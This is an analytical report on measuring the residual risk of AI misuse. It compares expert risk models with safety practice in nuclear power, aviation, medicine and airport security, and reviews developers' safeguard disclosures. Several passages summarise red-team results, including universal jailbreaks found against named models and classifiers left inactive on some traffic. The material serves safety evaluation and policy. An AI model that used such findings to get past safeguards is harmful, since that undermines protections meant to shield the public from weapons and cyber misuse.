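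Surveys like these take months, during which AI models change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) instead asks several leading AI models every week to estimate the probability of biological, cyber and other catastrophes. The best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters on a standard forecasting benchmark. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose outcomes are known, and very few of those questions are about catastrophes.

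### Models built on expert estimates

Analysts can estimate each factor of a risk and multiply the estimates, instead of estimating the overall risk directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for one scenario, in which individuals or groups of up to five people cause an epidemic. The model has six factors: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the probability that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

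Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helps with planning an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. The table gives central estimates with 90% ranges, all without safeguards or other new protections:

| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk of an epidemic, current baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
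| Annual risk with AI help | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, current baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Deaths per year with AI help | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates, which probably influenced them, and because individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap on several factors. Their uncertainty also grew with each step. The range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the number of deaths.

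In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts, whereas Righetti's model lets the number vary. If the only change were that one graduate in ten could make a virus, the expected toll would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If instead the only change were that one graduate in a million tried each year, it would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. Whether AI encourages attempts therefore matters a great deal, and none of the tests of safeguards measures this.

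For cyber attacks, the most detailed public risk models come from the research organisation SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. The researchers first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI. Experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve certain tasks on two hacking benchmarks.

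Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used "simulated experts", five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that each played a different specialist.

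On the one scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These three factors are multiplied together, so if each were 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

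In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a statistical effect. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out rare, very costly attacks. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $100 million, or $10.9 million on average. An estimator who expects AI to raise the usual cost to $3 million, but leaves out the rare $100 million attack, will get an average of $3 million, so AI will appear to reduce the damage.

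None of the nine models includes safeguards, so the results are estimates of pre-mitigation risk. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because determined people can still jailbreak leading models. They suggest adding safeguards as one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This is the s in the simple formula, but using one value for all nine scenarios would be misleading, because a state's hackers are much more likely to get past a safeguard than an amateur who writes phishing emails.

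### Is a rough number better than none?

Critics say such models are falsely precise. A figure like "14,000 deaths a year" looks like a measurement, and people who repeat it tend to drop the range, which here spans a factor of about 250. Observation is also too slow to correct the figure. Even if the annual risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to give 20 to 1 evidence for a risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5%.

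Some of the people who build risk models share these doubts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied SaferAI's method to cyber and biological misuse to propose limits on expected harm, and found the biological evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor".

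It is unclear whether splitting a question into factors improves the answer. An expert who estimates the overall risk directly can use everything they know about a model, including how it behaves in practice, whereas SaferAI's experts had to reason from benchmark tasks. Righetti's reviewers gave both kinds of estimate, and the two were usually similar. But the reviewers had just seen what their own factors implied, so the similarity is weak evidence that the two methods agree.

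Comparing Righetti's central estimates with Clymer and colleagues' safety threshold can also mislead, because the estimates are medians and the threshold refers to expected harm, which is a mean. When a range is this lopsided, the mean is far above the median. If the uncertainty around the 14,000 deaths is roughly lognormal (a common shape for products of uncertain factors), the mean is about four times as high, or nearly 60,000. A developer that compared the median with its threshold could conclude that a model was safe enough when the expected harm was above the threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how likely different levels of harm were over five years, so its results do not depend on a single average.

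The main reply to the critics is that companies still have to decide whether to release their models. A company that releases a model has judged the remaining risk acceptable, and if it only calls that risk "low", nobody can check its estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that building a risk model can help even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence. Nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe, but researchers can score the same forecasters on related questions that are settled sooner. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial put the outbreak risk at 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards, about half the figures for the whole group. The sample is small and covers only one trial, but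 accuracy on such questions is a better reason to prefer some forecasts than the forecasters' job titles.

The precision needed depends on the decision. In the illustrative example, the safeguards prevent 125 expected deaths a year, which is worth about $1.1 billion at the value of about $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses. Safeguards costing $10 million a year would therefore be worth having even if the estimate were 100 times too high. A promise that the model adds fewer than 50 expected deaths a year requires a much more accurate estimate. The estimate is 25, so the promise fails if the true figure is twice as high or more, and nobody knows the number of attempts, the damage or the chance of success accurately enough to rule that out.

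## How other industries state the risk that remains

Engineers and regulators in other fields have had to decide for decades how much risk to accept from events they have rarely or never seen. Some of them deal only with accidents, while others also face people who want to cause harm. They differ in what they measure, who checks the result and how much the public learns:

| Field | Main measure | Who checks it | What becomes public |
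|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Chance of core damage per reactor per year | A national regulator with access to the plant | Targets, incident reports and many risk studies |
| Airliners | Chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour | The authority that certifies the design | The standard and accident reports, but little of the manufacturer's evidence |
| Medical devices | Probability and severity of each harm | A regulator or an approved private body | The main remaining risks and many reports of injuries |
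| Hazardous industry in Britain | Each person's annual risk of death | A safety regulator | The limits, but usually not the full safety case |
| Software flaws | Severity, from 0 to 10 | The finder, the vendor and public databases | Most known flaws, usually once a fix exists |
| US airport checkpoints | Share of test weapons that get through | The agency's own testers and government auditors | That problems exist, but officially not the rates |

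### Nuclear power

To estimate the chance that a reactor core will melt, analysts draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with one of those failures and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. The analysts then multiply the probabilities along each branch of the event tree, as the simple formula for misuse risk does for a single branch. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the main and backup cooling systems each fail one time in 100, a break followed by both failures should happen once in 10 million years.

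The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this target would average about one case a century and have a 61% chance of none in 50 years. Fifty years without core damage would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet meets the target, so regulators also need a risk model.

The first large model of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called its method sound. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the ranges around them were "greatly understated". For one kind of failure to shut down in an emergency, the 1975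 team took the geometric mean of an upper and a lower bound about a million times apart. If the bounds are 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million, this gives 1 in 100,000, which looks like an estimate but has almost no evidence behind it.

The study also dealt poorly with failures that have a shared cause. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, all the new relays in the emergency shutdown circuit had the same defect because their plastic coating had not cured properly. In the cooling example, if one in ten failures of the main system also disables the backup, both systems are about 11 times as likely to fail together.

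Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study, argued that its average risk was most likely 12 times too high but conceded that its error ranges were too small by a factor of 13. People who disagreed about reactor safety could still agree that the published ranges were too narrow. Since AI risk models have much less data behind them, we should expect their ranges to be too narrow as well.

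Lewis and colleagues also examined how the study team had chosen what to include. An internal memo had described two ways to treat quality control at reactors, either collecting only evidence that it was adequate or examining the defects that inspectors had actually found. The memo's writer recommended the second, honest approach. The reviewers rejected an allegation of dishonesty, though one of them dissociated himself from that part of the review. They still strongly disapproved of the team's having seriously considered the first approach. The final study left out a long section on quality control, and the memo's writer later defended the omission partly because opponents of nuclear power could have misused the inspectors' findings. An AI company deciding which red-team results to publish faces the same temptation to leave out unfavorable findings.

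The study was still useful. It had identified small leaks, operator errors and disturbances in normal operation as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, an accident at Three Mile Island involved all three and melted part of a reactor core. Evidently, a risk model can identify the main sources of risk even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. AI developers could use their own risk models to decide which safeguard to test or improve next.

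The total is even less trustworthy for AI misuse because the failure rates are less stable. A pump's failure record at one plant is good evidence about the same type of pump at another plant next year, but a classifier's failure rate can rise overnight if somebody publishes a new jailbreak.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation authorities require any system failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had averaged about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically,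 and allowed each of these once in a billion hours.

The standard is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many systems on each aircraft. AI developers could also start from the total harm that society would tolerate and divide it among the routes an attacker might take, but they have no accident record on which to base that total.

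Littlewood and Strigini describe the standard as excluding software faults. Nobody could show by testing alone that complex software meets it, since the rule of three would require three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, considers a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running ten copies continuously would wait 114,155 years on average for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

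Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the easiest bugs to find are also the ones that cause the most failures. In one program Butler and Finelli discuss, testers removed six bugs and the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar pattern for a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing cut the failure rate by a factor of less than four. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so tests of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

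They also derive a simple rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system. If it has worked for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will work for another u hours is

t / (t + u)

The system therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long as it already has. Before Claude Fable 5 was released, attackers in Anthropic's bounty program spent about 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. By this rule, similar attackers would have a 50% chance of finding one in the next 1,000 hours and a 91% chance in the next 10,000.

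A developer's earlier safe products can justify starting with some confidence in the next one, but only a limited amount. If all we know is that n earlier products met a standard, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. Even this estimate is generous to AI developers, because it assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, when it is usually more capable, and that somebody established that the old ones met the standard.

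Aviation authorities mostly assess software by checking how manufacturers specify, write, review and test it. The main standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Checking the development process depends on engineers being able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. AI developers can't do this for a classifier, because its behaviour comes from training.

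AI developers are better off than aircraft makers in another respect. Butler and Finelli show that their objection depends on how often a system receives inputs. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a month would need only 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. Serious attackers are rare, so a developer can send a classifier more dangerous requests in a day than they will send in years. Testing time is then no longer the main obstacle, but the developer still needs requests that resemble real attacks and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's answers often takes longer than producing them.

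AI safeguards may not need to meet aviation's standard of one failure in a billion, since a single harmful answer rarely leads to a catastrophe. But the evidence so far falls far short of that standard. Even 3,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks show only that a system breaks less than once per 1,000 hours, which is the least reliable end of what Butler and Finelli call "moderate reliability".

### Why backups fail together

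Hardware engineers achieve very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. Software engineers hoped to do the same by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider a system of three versions that runs once a second. Each version fails on one run in a million, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. They calculate that the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions failed independently. Without that assumption, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours, or never.

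In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never share a mistake, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that each version fails on half of the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so that it fails on one input in 200 overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 40,000, but because their failures all fall among the same hard inputs, they would fail together on one in 400.

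Testing can reveal this kind of dependence but can hardly rule it out. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of running the system. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would overestimate the system's reliability about 300-fold.

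An AI developer's refusal training, input classifier and output classifier probably fail on some of the same inputs, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. Attackers search for those inputs, whereas aircraft encounter difficult conditions only by chance. A developer therefore has to attack the complete system and record which layer stopped each attempt. Layers that use different information, such as the wording of a request and who pays for the account, should share fewer weaknesses.

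### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices follow the international standard ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For each hazard, the maker first tries to design the danger out, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and finally warns users. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the maker sets its own criteria. If a risk is still too high by those criteria and cannot practicably be reduced further, the maker may go ahead only if the medical benefits outweigh it. The maker also has to judge all the remaining risks together, because many small ones can add up to an unacceptable total.

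The maker must also tell users about significant residual risks, keep collecting information after the device goes on sale, and revise its risk estimates when needed. Both duties would suit AI developers, though disclosure is harder for them because a detailed description of a safeguard's weakness, unlike a warning about a side effect, also helps attackers. Developers can avoid most of this problem by publishing how often a safeguard fails and how much work it takes to break, but not the method.

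Collecting information after release is also harder for AI developers than for device makers. Patients and hospitals usually have good reasons to report an injury, but people who misuse a model have reason to hide what they did. A developer that only waits for reports will therefore learn much less, so it also needs planted tests and audits.

The argument that benefits justify the remaining risk applies poorly to AI models. A patient can refuse a risky implant, and one who accepts it also receives the benefit. An AI model mainly benefits its users and developer, but the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. This makes it harder to justify letting the company alone decide whether the benefits are large enough.

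When device makers classify software under IEC 62304, a companion standard, they assume that it will fail and ask how badly someone could be hurt. The equivalent for AI is to set s = 1 and calculate the harm as if every attacker got past the safeguards. This overstates the residual risk, but it shows how much depends on safeguards whose failure rate nobody can establish.

### Britain's limits on risk

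Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes limits on risk. It treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so they have to adopt a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE has also proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at any single major industrial site should happen less than once in 5,000 years.

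The limits for individuals and for large accidents can lead to opposite conclusions when applied to AI misuse. In Righetti's scenario of AI-assisted bioterrorism without safeguards, the central estimates were 14,000 deaths a year and a 1% annual chance of an epidemic. In a population of eight billion, 14,000 deaths a year is an average annual risk of about 1 in 570,000 per person, far below the limit for the public. But a 1% annual chance of an epidemic is 50 times HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths. The comparison is rough, because that limit applies to one industrial site and the estimate covers all attackers. Still, a developer that reported only the risk to the average person could make a serious chance of catastrophe look negligible.

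The duty to keep reducing risk applies to AI better than the limits do. To decide whether another classifier is worth its cost, a developer needs to estimate how much risk it would remove, which is easier than estimating the total. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that companies that merely follow a software standard may miss chances to reduce risk, and that measuring failure rates can reveal them. Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, concedes that such measurement will not be practical for every system.

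### The Nimrod safety case

British regulators often ask the operator of a hazardous system for a safety case, the kind of argument that Clymer and colleagues adapted to AI misuse. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The UK government's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), became the best-known criticism of safety cases that companies write to reassure.

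Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the Nimrod inquiry, summarised its findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He said that the aircraft's manufacturers took four years to write the safety case. The people who flew and maintained the planes had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. It left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

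According to the review's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left "Open" and "Unclassified". The customer was also inclined to believe that the aircraft was safe. The London Review of Books quotes the review as blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. AI developers and their customers could easily make the same mistake about models that have not yet contributed to a catastrophe, even though those models have a much shorter record.

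Haddon-Cave thinks that safety cases are invaluable when used properly. But military safety cases were often so long that nobody could find the main dangers in them, and they gave as much space to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones. Their writers tried to show that a system was safe when they should have asked what could make it unsafe. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure, but seldom whether the argument was right. Haddon-Cave also warned against diagrams, some of them yards long, that break a safety claim down into boxes, because readers can mistake complexity for a good argument. AI safety cases often use such diagrams.

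To counter these habits, the review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving frontline staff a major role in writing them. A risk case would argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and would list what still needs work. The review also called for a single regulator for all military airworthiness, which the government accepted in principle, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. For an AI model, the frontline staff would be the people who review flagged conversations and the red-teamers who have broken the safeguards on earlier versions. They should be able to add a risk to the risk case without the launch team's approval.

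The Nimrod's safety case is one of many that have been wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should do about the fact that expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident risk are "so often wrong", even when nobody is dishonest. One answer is to include the chance of a mistake in the estimate. Suppose a safety case puts the annual risk at one in a million, but one in 100 such cases contains an error that hides a risk of one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the chance that the safety case is wrong. No AI safety case has a long enough record to justify assuming an error rate below one in 100.

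### When the hazard is a person

The methods described so far were built for hazards that do not adapt to efforts to control them. The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage, and Lewis and colleagues approved, because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. AI misuse consists of deliberate acts, so an estimate of its risk cannot exclude them.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to calculate the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree that ran from how often a group starts an attack, through the choice of target and biological agent, to the number of deaths. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Academies objected that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. Terrorists observe the defences and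 choose what they expect to work. The National Academies advised DHS not to use the assessment for decisions until it had corrected this and other flaws.

The objection matters most when someone uses the model to judge a defence. Suppose that 80% of attackers use one company's AI model and get past its safeguards 60% of the time. The rest split evenly between two rival models, where they succeed 20% and 10% of the time. Overall, 51% succeed. The first company then improves its safeguards, cutting the success rate there to 5%. An analyst who assumes that attackers will keep choosing models as before predicts an overall success rate of 7%. If all attackers switch to the rival with the weaker safeguards, the rate is 20%.

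The National Academies proposed models in which the attacker chooses whatever maximises the expected damage. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investment and picks the best attack, and the defender then limits the damage. The National Academies call this very conservative, because real groups have limited skill and information and may want something other than the highest death toll. Similarly, a novice may never try a second AI model. An analyst can calculate the risk once with the attacker's choice fixed and once with the attacker making the best choice, then treat the two results as the ends of a range. In the example, that range runs from 7% to 20%.

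The National Academies also suggested dropping the estimate of how often attacks begin, one of the two "most problematic stages" in the tree, and calculating the risk given that someone attacks. AI developers could follow this advice by reporting the expected added harm per serious attempt, which leaves out the number of attempts, N. This is enough to compare two sets of safeguards if N stays the same, but a government deciding whether to allow a release still needs some idea of how many people will try.

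Intelligent attackers adapt, and red teams partly address this problem because they adapt too. The National Academies recommend them as an inexpensive way for decision-makers to learn what they have overlooked. However, red teams only reveal weaknesses and don't directly show which defence is worth paying for. The same is true of red teams that attack AI models, however skilled they are.

### Software flaws

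Software companies face adversaries every day, but they mostly deal with one flaw at a time and seldom try to estimate the total risk to their customers. A publicly known flaw usually gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage this could do. FIRST, which maintains the system, warns that the basic score measures severity, not risk. A flaw with a score of 9.8 in a program nobody uses is less urgent than one with a score of 6 in a program criminals are already attacking. The proposed severity scale for jailbreaks has the same limitation.

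FIRST therefore also publishes an estimate of the chance that someone will exploit each flaw within 30 days, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have already used. Researchers can test FIRST's forecasts quickly because there are so many flaws and attacks. Confirmed catastrophic uses of jailbreaks are far too rare to test forecasts of them this way, but researchers could test forecasts of how soon a jailbreak will spread or stop working.

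A software company has to wait for its customers to install a patch, while an AI company can change a model on its own servers for everyone at once. But fixing a jailbreak is harder than fixing a software bug. A patch usually corrects a specific error in the code, and testers can confirm that the error is gone, whereas a classifier that has learned to block one jailbreak may miss a variation on it. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones, so a developer that counts every blocked jailbreak as an eliminated risk will underestimate the risk that remains.

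### Airport checkpoints

The most direct measurements of a safeguard against attackers come from US airports. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas et al., 2015) reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 88% to 99%. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of about 80% in a similar operation.

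Both figures came from the press, because the government classifies the results. The unclassified summary by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reports only that investigators found vulnerabilities and made eight recommendations. Without the number of tests and the methods, outsiders can't tell how much screening improved. Secrecy makes sense for details that could help an attacker, but a single overall rate would reveal very little.

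The rate also means little unless we know how skilled the testers were. Fishel and colleagues described the 2015 testers as "Red Teams" and recalled that a former head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs the checkpoints, had called such teams "super terrorists" who knew every procedure. But Roth (2015), the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told Congress in *TSA* that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". If beating a checkpoint 95% of the time takes an expert, most attackers would do worse, but if untrained auditors can do it, many attackers could too.

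Roth's auditors tested whole checkpoints in normal operation at eight airports and found "layers of security simply missing". Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, similarly reports that the TSA did not enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports, and that some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices. In a comparable AI failure, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractor traffic for almost a year.

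An organisation that tests itself may also get flattering results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared covert checkpoint tests by local airport staff with tests of the same scenarios by TSA headquarters staff. In each of three six-month periods, the local testers reported detection rates that exceeded the headquarters rates by more than the TSA's quality standard allowed. GAO found some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they took place, and at another, a screener said that staff often knew a test was under way because the testers used the same bag every time. The TSA had been reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. AI developers could run the same check cheaply if they had an outside team repeat a sample of their internal tests and published both sets of results.

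Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for resolving them, and the agency had formally resolved none by the end of that period. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. A count of weaknesses found is therefore a poor measure of safety unless it is reported with the number fixed and how long the fixes took.

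Roth's list of plots against US aviation since 2001 includes no bomb that an attacker carried through an American checkpoint. If checkpoints missed 95% of weapons and ten people a year had tried, nine or ten would have got through each year. So very few people can have tried, either because few wanted to or because the prospect of a search deterred them. In the simple formula, N was tiny even though s was close to 1. AI developers can't count on the same deterrence, because asking a chatbot a forbidden question from home is much less risky than carrying a bomb into an airport.

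Roth told Congress that the tests were possible only because the auditors had "unfettered access" to information, and attacked a Justice Department memo that let agencies decide what their auditors could see. Access also let the auditors compare more than 900,000 airport workers with an intelligence database, though it took them 18 months to get permission. They found 73 people with active credentials and terrorism-related codes. The TSA had not been receiving all of those codes. UK AISI tests AI safeguards only with the companies' agreement, and it could not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because the version it received was misconfigured. An inspector with a legal right of access could have demanded a working version before the launch.

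## What developers publish about their safeguards

Outsiders rarely get the kind of access to AI safeguards that auditors had when they tested security at American airports. Most of what they know about a model's safeguards comes from its developer, which usually publishes a system card with each major release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all of its models at a given date. The first came out in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August.

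Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9. Like the previous pair, they are one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table compares figures for Fable 5.2's predecessor with those for OpenAI's recent models and Reflection AI's open-weight model, Beam.

| | Anthropic (Fable 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and GPT-6) | Reflection AI (Beam) |
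|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber | Biology |
| Dangerous ability | 245 working exploits in 250 attempts on known Firefox flaws, without safeguards | Rated "High" in both domains | 61% on practical questions about human pathogens |
| Result with safeguards | Automated attacks got useful answers to 2 of 200 cyber questions | GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak tests | Refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests |
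| Testers and effort | Trajectory Labs: 74 hours. 10a Labs: over 6,700 prompts. Gray Swan: automated attacks | UK AISI: several rounds on GPT-5.6. Four private red teams: over a month | Ten novices with five hours each |
| Breaks still open | None of "critical severity" known | OpenAI worked to block those reported, but UK AISI expects to find more | Anyone can train the refusals away |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.34% on Claude.ai, not counting classifiers | About 1% of safe biology prompts (GPT-5.6 Sol) | – |
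| Stated ground for release | Catastrophic risk is "low, but still not negligible" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" | No material uplift for novices |

We can't use these figures to rank the developers, because the tests differ. A figure may also cover only some of a system's safeguards. Anthropic, for example, tested Fable 5.1's refusals without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. Through the API, the model gave harmful help on 5.3% of harmful requests, up from 3.1% for Fable 5. On Claude.ai, where standing instructions reinforce the refusals, the figure was 0.5% for both models. Anthropic graded the answers strictly, and many of the failures concerned illegal drugs. These figures are useful for judging how well the model itself refuses, but they are not estimates of residual risk.

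The false alarm rate of 0.34% has the same limitation, because classifiers add their own false alarms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. After the August change to its biology safeguards, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research.

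### Rules for accepting the risk

The grounds for release in the table are all qualitative, as are those in Google's and Meta's frameworks. Google may release a dangerous model if it judges the residual risk acceptable, and Meta requires safeguards for a model that would substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Each company also decides whether it has met its own rule.

Anthropic gave a more detailed rule in February. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic then judged its own argument strong enough. But the rule doesn't make clear whether, for example, raising the annual chance of an attack from 0.10% to 0.15% would count as significant. That is an increase of 50%, or 0.05 percentage points.

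Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web reports that the threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, since Anthropic also says they may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers.

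In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an independent review of the August document, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. Anthropic has already done the latter by restricting the use of Mythos 5.1 for dual-use biology, even though it judged the model to be below the new threshold. This was cautious, but it also shows that outsiders can't predict the company's actions from its thresholds.

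Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Numerical targets

xAI, the company behind Grok, set a simple target. Its 2025 framework made it a condition of release that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. FAR.AI's tests show how little such a target can mean. Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied with only 15 of the 360 harmful goals (4.2%), even with ten tries at each, so on those questions it would have met the target. Yet random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for it. A limit on answered requests is useful only if it also applies to people who use jailbreaks.

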